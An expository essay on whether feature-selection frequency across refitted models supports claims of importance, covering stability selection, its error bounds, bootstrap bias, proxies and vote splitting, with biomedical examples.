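# Are explanations built on how often features recur across models trustworthy?

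## What recurrence measures, and what it is taken to show

Research on feature importance studies which of a model's inputs, or features, matter. A feature might be a patient's age or the activity of one gene in a tissue sample. A single fitted model is an unreliable guide, because a slightly different set of patients, or a different random starting point, can produce an equally accurate model that uses other features. Since the mid-1980s statisticians have therefore refitted models many times and counted how often each feature reappears. The reasoning, according to *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms*, is that features with stronger effects will return in nearly every refit, while the others may come and go by chance. Biomedical researchers now use these counts to pick genes for diagnostic tests and drug development, and people who study the inside of neural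 networks make a similar argument about parts that reappear across training runs.

In a typical case, a team fits 100 models to classify tissue as diseased or healthy from the activity of thousands of genes. One gene ranks among the 50 most important in 90 of the models, and in its paper the team calls that gene a driver of the disease.

Akgüller, Balcı and Cioca (2026), in *A Ten-Gene Transcriptomic Biomarker Panel for Glioma Classification and Prognosis*, randomly resampled a set of 187 brain tumours 100 times. Each time, they ranked genes by how sharply their activity differed between glioblastoma and slower-growing tumours. Five genes reached the top 50 in 89 to 95 of the 100 rankings. They interpret this as a "reproducible biological selection", though they limit their findings to association. Wang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Transcriptomic characterization of key psoriasis-associated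 genes*, drew a stronger conclusion from less evidence. Four genes ranked in the top 30 of all four models they fitted, and they called these "driver genes" and screened chemical compounds against them. Calling a gene a driver is a prediction about what would happen if its activity were changed, but neither study changed the activity of any gene.

### The count and the quantity it estimates

Suppose an analyst fits $B$ models and writes $S^{(b)}$ for the set of features that model $b$ selects. The selection frequency of feature $j$ is the share of models that select it:

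$$\hat{\pi}_j = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} I\{j \in S^{(b)}\}$$

where $I$ equals 1 if the feature is in the set and 0 if it is not. This frequency estimates a selection probability, the chance that the same procedure would select the feature on a fresh draw of data and of whatever randomness the procedure uses. Wallisch, Dunkler and colleagues (2020), in *Selection of variables for multivariable models*, set out both quantities for regression models and point out that the probability depends on the selection method and on the number of observations. It belongs to a feature together with a procedure and a sample size, and a gene with a probability of 0.4 in a study of 150 patients may have one of 0.95 in a study of 5,000.

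Even a useless feature has some chance of being selected. Wallisch and colleagues simulated data with 17 candidate variables, nine of which had no effect. They used a common method that repeatedly drops the least significant variable until a standard score that weighs fit against model size stops improving. In large samples, the method still kept each useless variable about 16% of the time.

The selection rule sets the baseline frequency. If every model must select $k$ of $p$ features, the frequencies average $k/p$ whatever the data contain. In the glioma study that is 50 out of 5,000, or 0.01, so a frequency of 0.9 is far above the level expected by chance. *RobustModelMaker* (2026), a software framework, instead marks a feature as selected when its importance exceeds the median for that run. About half the features therefore pass in each run, so the frequencies would average about one half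 even if the data were pure noise.

The psoriasis study is hard to place on this scale. Its four models all ranked the same 74 genes, already chosen for their link to psoriatic lesions. The study found four genes that were in all four top-30 lists, while four random and unrelated rankings would produce two on average (74 × (30/74)⁴).

### What differs from one model to the next

A feature's frequency also depends on what the analyst varied between fits. Most biomedical studies vary the data. The bootstrap draws as many observations as the dataset holds, with replacement, so some patients appear several times and each draw leaves out about 37% of them. Subsampling draws fewer observations, often half, without replacement. Analysts use both to approximate drawing new patients from the same population and check whether a feature would still appear in the model.

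Bootstrap samples imitate new data imperfectly. In *ROOFS*, Bakhmach, Dufossé and colleagues (2026) studied 435 lung-cancer patients and found that one selection method chose 22 features on the full data but up to 72 on bootstrap samples. The increase disappeared when they subsampled 80% of the patients instead. They attribute it to repeated patients making weak local patterns look strong.

Other studies keep the data fixed and vary only the seed, the number that determines random choices in training, such as a network's initial weights or the order of the training examples. These studies test whether training finds the same features each time, but every model is trained on the same chance patterns in the data. If a harmless gene happens to be highly expressed among the sick patients in the sample, it can recur in all 100 models.

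Lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, has no random step once the analyst has fixed its penalty, so 100 seeds would give 100 identical models and every selected feature would score 1. On the full lung-cancer data, lasso selected 25 features. But when Bakhmach and colleagues refitted it on bootstrap samples of the patients, only 12 of the 25 were selected in at least half of the refits and none in all of them, while 255 of the 374 candidate features were selected at least once.

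An analyst may also vary hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the strength of lasso's penalty. These settings come from a list someone chose, because there is no population of settings to sample from. In a cancer-gene study, *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), the gene HMGCS2 reached the top 50 in 73 of 100 data splits under strong regularisation and in none under weak regularisation. Pooling the two settings equally would give a frequency of 37%, which is not the gene's frequency under either setting.

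### Sampling error, and the error that more runs do not remove

With $B$ independent runs, the standard error of a selection frequency is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi_j(1-\pi_j)}{B}}$$

For a frequency of 0.7 and $B = 100$, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.21/100}$, or about 0.046, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.61 to 0.79. This width matters when a paper applies a cut-off. *Stability and interpretability of penalized logistic regression models*, a study of breast-cancer risk, counts a predictor as stable above 0.70. With 100 runs, a feature whose true frequency is 0.65 would reach 0.70 about one time in six. The study used 1,000 runs, which reduces the standard error to about 0.014.

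Bootstrap samples of one dataset are independent of one another only conditional on that dataset. So increasing $B$ only brings the frequency closer to the value that endlessly resampling the same patients would produce, and that value can be far from the selection probability for new patients.

Wallisch and colleagues measured such a gap. In fresh simulated datasets of 750 people, the selection method found exactly the right set of variables 18.8% of the time. Bootstrap resampling, with 1,000 resamples per dataset, estimated this rate at 2.4% on average, while subsampling 80% of the observations gave 16.8%. The sampling error at 1,000 resamples is about half a percentage point, so practically all of the bootstrap's 16-point error was bias, which more resamples would not have removed. Theorems can bound how many irrelevant features pass a threshold, under stated assumptions, but those bounds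 also concern the procedure and its notion of relevance.

### Four meanings of importance

Readers take a high selection frequency to show at least four different things:

- **Reselection.** The procedure would pick the feature again on new data from the same source.
- **Predictive value.** Knowing the feature lowers the error of the best possible prediction in the population.
- **Model reliance.** One particular fitted model changes its output when the feature's value changes.
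- **Causal effect.** The outcome changes when somebody sets the feature by intervention.

*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of predictive value. Marginal importance is the drop in error when a feature is used alone, compared with predicting a constant. Conditional importance is the drop when the feature is added to all the others. The two can differ completely. For example, if an outcome is the product of two independent, zero-centred features plus noise, neither feature alone reduces the squared error, but each is indispensable once the other is known.

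*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) formally defines what it means for a feature to be irrelevant to prediction, to a fitted function and to the outcome under intervention. It gives small examples in which a feature is irrelevant in one sense but not another. Two of them, a causal chain and a pair of duplicate features, can be combined into a single example that distinguishes all four meanings.

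Suppose an inherited trait $X$ raises the level of a protein $M$, with $M = X + E$, where $X$ and $E$ are independent and each has variance 1. $M$ alone determines disease severity, $Y = M$. A second protein, $P$, rises and falls exactly with $M$ but has no effect on the disease. The analyst's procedure keeps only the best predictor of $Y$ and breaks ties at random. One of the resulting models kept $P$.

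| Feature | Selection probability | Variance explained alone | Added once the other two are known | Reliance of the model that kept P | Effect on disease of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (trait) | 0 | 50% | 0 | none | yes |
| M (protein) | 0.5 | 100% | 0 | none | yes |
| P (copy) | 0.5 | 100% | 0 | total | none |

The trait $X$ is a cause but never recurs. The copy $P$ recurs in half the runs, though it adds no information beyond $M$ and has no effect on health, and one model relies on it entirely. If the software broke ties by column order and $P$ came first, $P$ would recur in all 100 runs and $M$ in none.

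Real data contain features much like $P$. Wallisch and colleagues also analysed health screenings of 4,769 Austrian men and found that the use of blood-pressure medication entered the model in 98.5% of subsamples. Men who took it had about twice the rate of heart attacks and other cardiovascular events, with the other variables held equal. Few readers would conclude that the pills cause heart attacks, because doctors prescribe them to men who already have high blood pressure. The prescription is a proxy that predicts the outcome because it goes along with a cause. Readers don't have this background for a gene that few people have studied, so the same 98.5% would look like the discovery of a cause.

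Sun and Jiang (2026), in *Multi-Omics Integration Identifies Epithelial-Stromal-Immune Co-Regulators Bridging Ulcerative Colitis and Colorectal Cancer*, tested the causal reading. They looked for genes that three algorithms all selected as separating inflamed bowel tissue from normal tissue, and found four in the full data, including S100P. All four were selected together in only 0.3% of 1,000 bootstrap resamples, so they treated the list only as a source of hypotheses. They then used Mendelian randomisation, which treats inherited variants that raise or lower a gene's activity as a natural experiment, and found no effect of S100P on colorectal cancer. The design had an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio as small as 1.07 per standard deviation.

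The null result is limited because the variants came from blood and reflect lifelong activity, whereas Sun and Jiang's hypothesis concerns activity that inflammation switches on in the bowel lining. The algorithms had also selected S100P for recognising colitis, while the genetic test was about cancer. Still, the case shows how easily a paper can treat models' agreement on one question as evidence about another, though these authors, unusually, checked before doing so.

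The meanings agree under some conditions. Raskutti and colleagues prove that if an experimenter assigns a feature's values at random, the feature is unrelated to the outcome exactly when it has no causal effect on it. Gene activity in stored tissue samples was not randomly assigned, and resampling the samples cannot change that. Raskutti and colleagues also note that a conclusion about importance may be stable but concern the wrong kind of relevance.

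### Scores, and sets of equally good models

Many studies compute an attribution, a score for how much a feature contributes to a model's output or accuracy. They then count how often each feature ranks high, rather than how often it has a nonzero coefficient. Most of these studies use one of four attribution methods.

Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the patients and measures how much the model's error rises. Leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO, removes the feature, refits the model and compares the errors. In the example above, the two methods give different results for $P$. Shuffling $P$ greatly increases the error of the model that kept it, while removing $P$ and refitting does not increase the error, because the procedure selects $M$ instead.

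SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. It reveals a patient's feature values one at a time, in every possible order, records how much each one changes the model's prediction, and averages these changes for each feature. The same averaging can divide predictive value in the population. In the example, it would give one sixth of the explained variance to $X$ and five twelfths each to $M$ and $P$. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen stress that crediting a proxy in this way is not a mistake, because the Shapley value is meant to share out overlapping information.

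LIME explains a single prediction. It makes many slightly altered copies of the input, collects the model's outputs for them, and fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the input. The coefficients of that linear model are the scores.

SHAP and LIME, as analysts usually apply them, describe a fixed model. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) separates this kind of attribution from measures that target the population, such as LOCO. Neither kind yields a causal effect, as *xplainfi* (2026), a software package that implements several of these measures, makes explicit. Researchers still commonly infer causes from the scores. *HYAL3 as a therapeutic target for pulmonary arterial Hypertension–Cardiomyopathy comorbidity* takes the gene with the highest SHAP value among four in one random forest (a model that pools many decision trees), calls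 it "the primary molecular driver", and searches for drugs that target it.

Scores from one model also leave out other models that would have done as well. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given class whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best. In the example, it includes every weighted mixture $wM + (1-w)P$. These mixtures are all perfect, but their reliance on $P$ ranges from none to total. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, showed that the set can vary greatly between bootstrap samples of the same data. Across 500 samples from one dataset of 124 observations, the number of models in the set ranged from ten to more than ten thousand. On one sample, the importance of one feature ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the good models, so some of them did not rely on it, while on another sample the range was 0.33 to 0.36 and all of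 them did. A selection frequency usually counts only one model from each sample's set, and which one depends on the training algorithm.

### Counting selections and averaging scores

Researchers combine models mainly by counting how many rank a feature highly or by averaging the feature's importance scores, and the choice can reverse a ranking. *Ensemble Machine Learning on Bulk RNA-Seq Identifies 17-Gene Signature*, a breast-cancer study, uses counting and keeps only genes that rank in the top 100 for all five of its classifiers. *Leveraging Multi-Model Machine Learning Algorithms for Tumor–Normal Classification and Discovery of Biomarkers*, a colorectal-cancer study, uses averaging. It takes each gene's mean absolute SHAP value over ten data splits, rescales and combines the results of five models, and keeps the 30 highest-scoring genes.

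Suppose one gene scores 0.01 in 90 out of 100 models, enough for the top 50 each time, and zero in the rest. Another scores 0.5 in ten models and zero in the other 90. The first gene ranks higher by count, 90 to 10, but the second ranks higher by average score, 0.05 to 0.009. A count leaves out the size of each contribution, and an average leaves out how many models made it. An average of absolute values also loses the direction, so a gene that raises predicted risk in half the models and lowers it in the other half can still rank near the top.

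Both operations explain each model separately and then combine the explanations. An analyst can instead average the models' predictions first and explain the single combined model. This approach was more accurate in the simulations in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026).

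## What statistical theory guarantees about frequently selected features

Statisticians used selection frequency to choose features for more than 25 years before anyone proved how many useless ones a given cut-off would let through. *State-of-the-art in selection of variables and functional forms in multivariable analysis* (Sauerbrei, Perperoglou and colleagues, 2019) traces the practice to Gong in 1982, Chen and George in 1985, and Altman and Andersen in 1989. Analysts kept the features whose "bootstrap inclusion frequency" exceeded a threshold, which they chose by judgement. Two interchangeable features could split the selections, leaving each at only about 50% and both below the threshold.

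In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2009) used half-size subsamples and proved a threshold-dependent limit on the average number of irrelevant features that pass.

### How stability selection works

Meinshausen and Bühlmann developed the method mainly with lasso, which chooses the coefficients $\beta_j$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i}\Big(y_i-\sum_{j}x_{ij}\beta_j\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j}|\beta_j|$$

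The squared differences measure how badly the model fits the outcomes $y_i$. The penalty adds $\lambda$ for every unit of a coefficient's absolute value. If a feature improves the fit by less than it adds to the penalty, lasso sets its coefficient to exactly zero, so lasso selects features as it fits the model. A larger $\lambda$ usually leaves fewer features.

Someone has to choose the penalty. Cross-validation, the usual method, picks the value that best predicts observations left out of the fit, and it tends to keep too many features. Stability selection does not require a single value:

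1. Choose a range of penalties.
2. Draw half of the observations at random, without replacement.
3. Fit lasso at every penalty in the range and record which features have nonzero coefficients.
4. Repeat with new half-samples, usually about 100 times.
5. Compute each feature's selection frequency at each penalty. The resulting curve is the feature's stability path.
6. Keep the features whose highest frequency anywhere on the path reaches a threshold $\tau$, typically between 0.6 and 0.9.

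Any other selection method can replace lasso. When there are more features than observations, the 100 fits on half the data take about three times as much computation as ten-fold cross-validation.

### The limit on false selections

Let $p$ be the number of candidate features and $q$ the average number that the procedure selects from one half-sample, at any penalty in the range. Let $V$ be the number of noise features that pass the threshold, where a noise feature is one whose coefficient in the true model is zero. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that, for a threshold above one half,

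$$E(V)\le\frac{q^2}{(2\tau-1)\,p}$$

The average runs over fresh datasets from the same source, so a particular dataset can produce more false selections than the bound.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The noise features must be exchangeable, so swapping any of them would leave the pattern of selection probabilities unchanged. Independent noise features meet this condition, and so do normally distributed ones that are all equally correlated with one another, provided they are unrelated to the real features. Genes generally do not, because some noise genes are strongly correlated with a gene that matters and others are not. The procedure must also do no worse than random guessing, meaning that the ratio of real to noise features among its selections is at least the ratio among all the candidates.

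Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested the method on 115 samples of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*. The outcome was the rate at which the bacteria produced riboflavin (vitamin B2), and the features were the activity levels of 4,088 genes. They picked six genes at random from the 200 most strongly associated with the outcome, then shuffled the values of the other 4,082 across samples to remove any real link to riboflavin. With a penalty chosen by cross-validation, lasso kept 14 of the shuffled genes. On the stability paths, four of the six unshuffled genes rose above every shuffled one. With the randomised lasso, which also varies the penalties at random, all six did.

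The shuffling made this test easier than a real study because no shuffled gene could act as a proxy for an unshuffled one. The team applied the same permutation to all 4,082 genes, which preserved their correlations with one another but removed their correlations with the six unshuffled genes.

In a harder test, Meinshausen and Bühlmann kept the correlations between features by taking the features of two real datasets and simulating outcomes from one to twelve of them, in 72 settings with 20 runs each. They set a limit of 2.5 false selections, stricter than the 4 that the formula gives for their settings, and report that the method controlled false selections well at that level.

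Other selection methods can exceed the bound. *Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection* (2017) describes simulations with the bound set to one false selection. Lasso averaged 0.20 false selections. Group lasso, which selects predefined groups of features together, averaged 1.27, and SIOL, which uses a more complex structure, averaged 4.95. The averages varied even more with the type of input data, with values below 0.01 for three types and 12.95 for another.

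### Why the bound holds, and which features it counts

Shah and Samworth (2011) removed both assumptions in *Variable selection with error control* by changing which features the bound counts. Their version randomly splits the observations into two halves, selects features on each half, and repeats this with many such splits.

For one feature and one pair, let $a$ equal 1 if the procedure selects the feature on one half and 0 if it does not, and let $b$ record the same for the other half. Since $(1-a)(1-b)$ cannot be negative, $ab\ge a+b-1$. Averaging over all pairs gives

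$$\tilde\pi_j\ge 2\hat\pi_j-1$$

where $\hat\pi_j$ is the feature's ordinary selection frequency and $\tilde\pi_j$ is the share of pairs in which both halves select it. A feature that reaches the threshold $\tau$ must therefore win joint selection in at least a share $2\tau-1$ of the pairs. At a threshold of 0.9, that is 80% of them.

Joint selection is rare for a feature with a low selection probability. The halves have no observations in common, so if one half selects the feature with probability $\pi_j$, both do with probability $\pi_j^2$. For a probability of 0.02, this is 0.0004. Markov's inequality then limits how often the joint share can be large: a non-negative quantity with mean $\mu$ reaches a level $c$ with probability at most $\mu/c$. So

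$$P(\hat\pi_j\ge\tau)\le\frac{\pi_j^2}{2\tau-1}$$

With $\pi_j=0.02$ and $\tau=0.9$, the feature passes in at most one dataset in 2,000.

The sum of these probabilities over all features whose selection probability is no higher than the average, $q/p$, is at most $q^2/((2\tau-1)p)$, the same formula as before. This derivation works for any selection procedure and any number of pairs, even one. The original theorem assumed the analyst used every possible half-sample, and there are already 6,435 of those for 15 observations.

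Shah and Samworth's bound limits how many features with low selection probability pass the threshold, whether or not those features are noise. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) explains that under Meinshausen and Bühlmann's assumptions, every noise feature has at most an average selection probability, so the bound also limits how many noise features pass. Without those assumptions, the features with low selection probability can be completely different from the noise features.

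In the disease example in the previous section, if the software always breaks ties in favour of the copy $P$, then $P$ has a selection probability of 1 and the protein $M$ has a selection probability of 0. With one selection from three features and a threshold of 0.9, Meinshausen and Bühlmann's bound on the expected number of noise features that pass is 0.42. If the true model is $Y = M$, then $P$ is a noise feature that passes in every dataset, so the bound fails. Both of its assumptions fail too. Shah and Samworth's bound still holds, but only because it covers low-probability features, which here are the two causes, $X$ and $M$, and not $P$.

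All these probabilities are also for samples half the size of the full dataset, where a feature may be much less likely to be selected than in the full data.

### What the settings do to the bound

With 1,000 candidate features, the bound ranges from strict to useless:

| Features selected per half-sample | Threshold | Most low-probability features that pass, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
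| 20 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| 500 | 0.9 | 312.5 |
| 500 | 0.7 | 625 |
| 500 | 0.6 | 1,250 |

The number of features selected per fit affects the bound most, because the formula squares it. The bound limits the average number of false selections, not their share of the final list. An average of 0.5 false selections is reassuring if 20 features pass, but much less so if only one does.

The glioma study in the previous section used a fairly strict rule, the top 50 of 5,000 genes. With half-size subsamples and a threshold of 0.89 fixed in advance, the formula would limit the expected number of falsely selected genes to at most 0.64.

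The software framework *RobustModelMaker* is at the other extreme, because its above-median rule selects about half of the features each time. With $q=p/2$ and a threshold of 0.9, the formula gives $0.31p$, so nearly a third of all candidates could be low-probability features that pass. At the framework's default threshold of 0.7, the figure rises to $0.625p$.

One of its benchmarks uses 590 measurements from semiconductor manufacturing and a threshold of 0.6. The formula then gives $1.25p$, which is more than the number of features, $p$. The framework kept 308 of the 590 measurements. With only 20 resamples per selection, a feature that had an independent 50% chance of exceeding the median in each resample would reach 12 out of 20 about 25% of the time.

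The framework also resamples with the bootstrap, which the proof does not cover. It omits error control on the grounds that such control does not always carry over to models outside the linear family. But Shah and Samworth's bound holds for any selection procedure, and it is uninformative here because of the median rule. The 308 features predicted slightly better than all 590, with an AUC of 0.655 against 0.625 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). This supports using the 308 together for prediction, but it is weak evidence for any one of them.

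Repeating a fit with new seeds on the same data gives no such bound, because the proof needs two halves of the data with no observations in common. Suppose a feature looks predictive by chance in 2% of datasets, and the procedure always selects it in those. In that 2% of datasets, all 100 of 100 seeds would select the feature, so it would pass any threshold 40 times as often as the one in 2,000 calculated above. With 1,000 such features, an average of 20 would pass instead of at most 0.5.

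### When repetition finds the right set

A limit on false selections does not guarantee that the procedure finds the relevant features. Consistency theorems give conditions under which the probability of selecting exactly the right set approaches 1 as the amount of data grows. In the results below, the right set is the set of features with nonzero coefficients in a linear model that the theorem assumes is true.

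Lasso can select an irrelevant feature however much data it has. Meinshausen and Bühlmann give an example with 200 features in which the outcome is $X_1+X_2$ plus noise. A third feature, $X_3$, has no effect of its own but has a correlation of $\rho$ with each of the other two. One unit of coefficient on $X_3$ can roughly replace $\rho$ units on $X_1$ and $\rho$ units on $X_2$. If $\rho$ is above 0.5, using $X_3$ gives about the same fit with smaller coefficients in total. Lasso penalizes that total, so it includes $X_3$. Refitting on subsamples tends to repeat the mistake, because the correlations are about the same in each of them.

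The *irrepresentable condition* rules out such cases by requiring that no irrelevant feature be too easy to reconstruct from the relevant ones. The randomised lasso can work without this condition. In every fit, it multiplies each feature's penalty by a random factor between 1 and $1/\alpha$, where the analyst sets $\alpha$, usually between 0.2 and 0.8. When $X_3$ happens to be penalised more than $X_1$ and $X_2$, using it no longer lowers the total penalty, and lasso can drop it. In the example, the randomised lasso selected the two relevant features with probability close to 1, and $X_3$ much less often.

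Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that, with high probability, every feature with a large enough coefficient passes the threshold and no irrelevant feature does. They assume normally distributed noise, a threshold sufficiently close to 1 and a penalty above a minimum that depends on the noise level. They also assume that, within any group of features up to a certain size, no feature is nearly a weighted sum of the others.

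This last assumption is demanding. With $s$ relevant features, it applies to groups of $Cs^2$ features, and the theorem's inequality can hold only if $C$ is above 81. The assumption fails if these groups contain more features than there are observations, because they are then linearly dependent. So even with seven relevant features, the fewest the theorem allows, a study would need about 4,000 observations. The riboflavin data have 115, so the evidence for the method at that scale comes from experiments rather than the theorem.

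Francis Bach's Bolasso (2008) uses the strictest threshold. It fits lasso to bootstrap samples, keeps only the features that every fit selects, and refits the model on those. According to Meinshausen and Bühlmann, Bolasso is consistent if the number of features stays fixed as the sample grows and the penalty shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt{n}$. At that rate, lasso selects all the relevant features and adds irrelevant ones more or less at random, so few irrelevant features are selected in every bootstrap sample. If the penalty is too large, some may be. Real data can be far from these conditions. In the lung-cancer study in the previous section, no feature appeared in every bootstrap refit, so Bolasso would have returned an empty set.

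Researchers also use selection frequencies to discover the equations that govern a physical or biological system. In *Convergence of uncertainty estimates in Ensemble and Bayesian sparse model discovery*, Gao, Fasel and colleagues (2023) analyse one such method, E-SINDy. An analyst records quantities over time, such as the numbers of predators $x$ and prey $y$, and lists candidate terms for their equations, such as $x$, $xy$ and $x^2$. A regression estimates how much each term contributes to the rate of change and drops the terms with small coefficients. E-SINDy repeats this on bootstrap samples and keeps the terms whose selection frequency, which Gao and colleagues call the inclusion probability, exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

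For $n$ observations, $n$ bootstrap samples and $p$ candidate terms of which $s$ are real, their theorem gives these limits:

$$P(\text{any false term})\le(p-s)\,e^{(1-n\tau)/3}$$

$$P(\text{any missed term})\le s\,e^{-n(1-2\tau)^2/6}$$

With 30 candidates, 15 of them real, 100 observations and a threshold of 0.2, the limits are 2.7% and 3.7%. The theorem assumes that the candidates include the true terms, that the noise is normal with known variance, that there are more observations than candidates, and that the real coefficients are large relative to the noise.

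The limit on false terms is hard to accept for new data, because all the bootstrap samples come from one dataset and share its chance patterns. At $n=100$, the theorem's large-sample condition implies a cut-off of about three standard errors for a coefficient in a single fit. By a normal approximation, a useless term whose full-data estimate is 2.2 standard errors from zero will then appear in about 20% of the bootstrap fits. About 3% of useless terms have estimates at least that large by chance, so with 15 useless terms, roughly one dataset in three would produce a false term.

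Gao and colleagues' simulations give more direct support. Combining bootstrap fits improved selection when the candidate terms were independent. When the terms were mildly correlated, however, lasso performed poorly, and so the bootstrap version did too.

### Tighter bounds

The basic bound is usually far above the true number of errors because it relies on Markov's inequality, which allows for an extreme case where a feature's joint selection share is always either zero or exactly $2\tau-1$. Shah and Samworth saw nothing like this in their simulations. If the share's distribution has a single peak, the bound for 1,000 features, 20 selections, a threshold of 0.9 and 50 pairs falls from 0.5 to 0.17. A stronger assumption about the distribution's shape lowers it further. In the simulations they present, the average number of errors exceeded this tightest bound only once, at 1.034 against a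 limit of 1.

A tighter bound lets the analyst lower the threshold and keep more features for the same error limit. Shah and Samworth showed this on 62 colon tissue samples with 1,908 genes, using a limit of 0.1 low-probability genes and eight selections per half-sample. Replacing the basic bound with the tighter one raised the average number of selected genes from 0.5 to 2.3 and reduced the classification error from about 28% to about 17%.

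The original stability selection rule uses only each feature's highest selection frequency on the stability path. As Nouraie and Muller (2024) note in *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications*, it therefore evaluates each feature at the penalty most favorable to it. In *Integrated path stability selection*, Melikechi and Miller (2024) instead average over the whole path and obtain bounds that they describe as "orders of magnitude stronger" than earlier ones.

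Melikechi, Dunson and Miller (2024), in *Fast nonparametric feature selection with error control using integrated path stability selection*, extend the method to random forests and gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees. They give each feature the score

$$\text{efp}_j=\min\left\{\frac{0.05}{\text{average of }f(\hat\pi_j(\lambda))},\;p\right\}$$

where $f(x)=(2x-1)^3$ for frequencies of at least one half and 0 below that. The average runs over the range of penalties or importance cut-offs on a logarithmic scale, and the constant 0.05 determines how far that range extends. If an analyst keeps every feature with a score of at most $t$, the expected number of false positives is at most $t$.

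A feature with a frequency of 0.9 across the whole range scores about 0.1, while one that reaches 0.9 in only a tenth of the range and stays below one half elsewhere scores about 1. The original rule would treat the two alike. But the score depends only on selection frequencies, so a proxy that the procedure selects as often as a cause gets the same score.

Nouraie and Muller measure the stability of the whole selected set. Their score is 1 if every subsample gives the same set and about 0 if the selections are random. They look for the smallest penalty at which the score reaches 0.75, but found that in some applications no penalty achieves this. They argue that selections from such an unstable process are unlikely to be reliable. A high score does not show that selections are reliable, however, since a procedure that always picks the copy $P$ would score 1.

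### A narrow statement of the guarantee

*SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for patterns in DNA and RNA sequences with models simple enough for people to read. The system reruns its selection procedure on 100 half-samples, drawn as 50 complementary pairs, and reports how often each feature is selected. For any threshold on that frequency above one half, the paper states that there is a limit on the expected number of passing features "whose true selection probability is no better than chance". This is Shah and Samworth's guarantee, which does not cover whether the remaining features are biologically important.

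In one task, the system looked for features of the places where an enzyme pauses as it copies DNA into RNA. One model chose ten features from 404, each recording whether a particular base (one of the four letters of DNA) was at a particular position. The basic formula gives a bound of 0.31 for ten selections per half-sample and a threshold of 0.9. All ten features were close to the pause site, and several matched patterns that biologists had already reported. The biological interpretation rests on that earlier work, since the bound only concerns whether features would be selected again.

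On held-out sequences, SeqMaestro tests whether each feature separates the two classes and whether the model's predictions get worse without it. Resampling cannot replace these tests. They are particularly useful for features written by a language model that has seen labelled training sequences, because the bound assumes that the list of candidates was fixed independently of the data. SeqMaestro also repeats the analysis with shuffled labels, where it should find nothing, and with simulated labels that depend on five known features, which it should recover.

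Saveliev and colleagues write that, even with these checks, their tests cannot in general distinguish a cause from a proxy or from an artefact of how researchers built the dataset. They also consider resampling one dataset weaker evidence than replication in independent data.

### Effect size, causes and missed features

None of the limits on false selections implies that a frequently selected feature has a large effect. Suppose a procedure selects a feature when its estimated effect is more than two standard errors from zero, and the feature's correlation with the outcome is 0.02. The feature explains only 0.04% of the variance, so it hardly helps predict the outcome. The procedure would still select it in about 7% of half-samples of 500 people and in 99% of half-samples of 50,000.

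The bounds also don't establish causation, because they describe how a procedure behaves on more data of the same kind. The blood-pressure medication in the Austrian health data is only a proxy, yet it would pass any of the usual thresholds, and the bound would still be correct.

A procedure with a low false-selection bound can still miss nearly every important feature, since a procedure that selects nothing makes no false selections. Shah and Samworth limit how many features with high selection probability a procedure leaves out, but only for thresholds below one half, where their basic limit on false selections no longer applies. Their result also does not cover important features that the procedure rarely selects. The consistency theorems cover missed features only when their coefficients are large enough and the conditions above hold. In one simulated dataset with 500 features, 20 of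 them real, Melikechi and colleagues allowed an average of two false positives. Their gradient-boosting version selected no false features but missed ten of the real ones.

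## Why important features can recur rarely and unimportant ones often

An important feature can fall below a selection threshold because the dataset contains another version of it. Interchangeable features split the selections between them, which statisticians call vote splitting. If a laboratory replaced one measurement of a protein with ten interchangeable ones, the selection frequency per measurement could drop from 100% to about 10%, although the protein's role in the disease would be the same.

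Conversely, a feature can appear in every model even if changing it would not affect the outcome, or even if it is unrelated to the outcome.

### How near-duplicates split the selections

Many statisticians had noticed that lasso tends to keep one feature from a group of close relatives. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved it for a simple case. An outcome depends on a hidden cause $Z$ and an observed feature $X_3$:

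$$Y=\beta_Z Z+X_3+\varepsilon$$

$Z$ and $X_3$ are independent, each with variance 1, and $\beta_Z$ is slightly above 1, so $Z$ matters slightly more than $X_3$. The analyst cannot observe $Z$ but has two proxies for it, $X_1=Z+\zeta_1$ and $X_2=Z+\zeta_2$, with small, independent measurement errors of equal variance.

As lasso's penalty falls from a very high level, the first feature to enter is the one most correlated with the outcome. Both proxies are more correlated with the outcome than $X_3$ is, and chance differences in their measurement errors determine which of them enters first. Suppose $X_1$ does. The model then accounts for most of $Z$'s contribution, so $X_2$ has little left to explain. $X_3$ carries separate information and enters next.

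Theorem 1 in the paper shows that, as the sample grows, the probability that $X_1$ enters first and $X_3$ second approaches one half, and by symmetry the same holds for $X_2$ and then $X_3$. Under stability selection, if every fit keeps the first two features to enter, the expected selection frequency therefore approaches 1/2 for each proxy and 1 for $X_3$ (Corollary 2). These are averages over datasets. In a single dataset, $X_1$ may happen to fit better than $X_2$, and half-samples of that dataset will then tend to favour $X_1$.

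This ranking is wrong for prediction. Faletto and Bien show that a proxy with error variance $\sigma^2$ predicts better on its own than a feature with coefficient $\beta_k$ exactly when

$$\frac{\beta_Z^2}{\beta_k^2}>1+\sigma^2$$

In the setting of the theorem, both proxies meet this condition against $X_3$.

The theorem covers a narrow case, since the second proxy could enter before $X_3$ if $Z$ had a much larger effect. The guarantee also improves very slowly with the sample size $n$. Its error term is proportional to $(\log n)^{3/2}/n^{1/4}$, a quantity that is still about 1.6 at a million observations, so the evidence for ordinary sample sizes comes from simulation.

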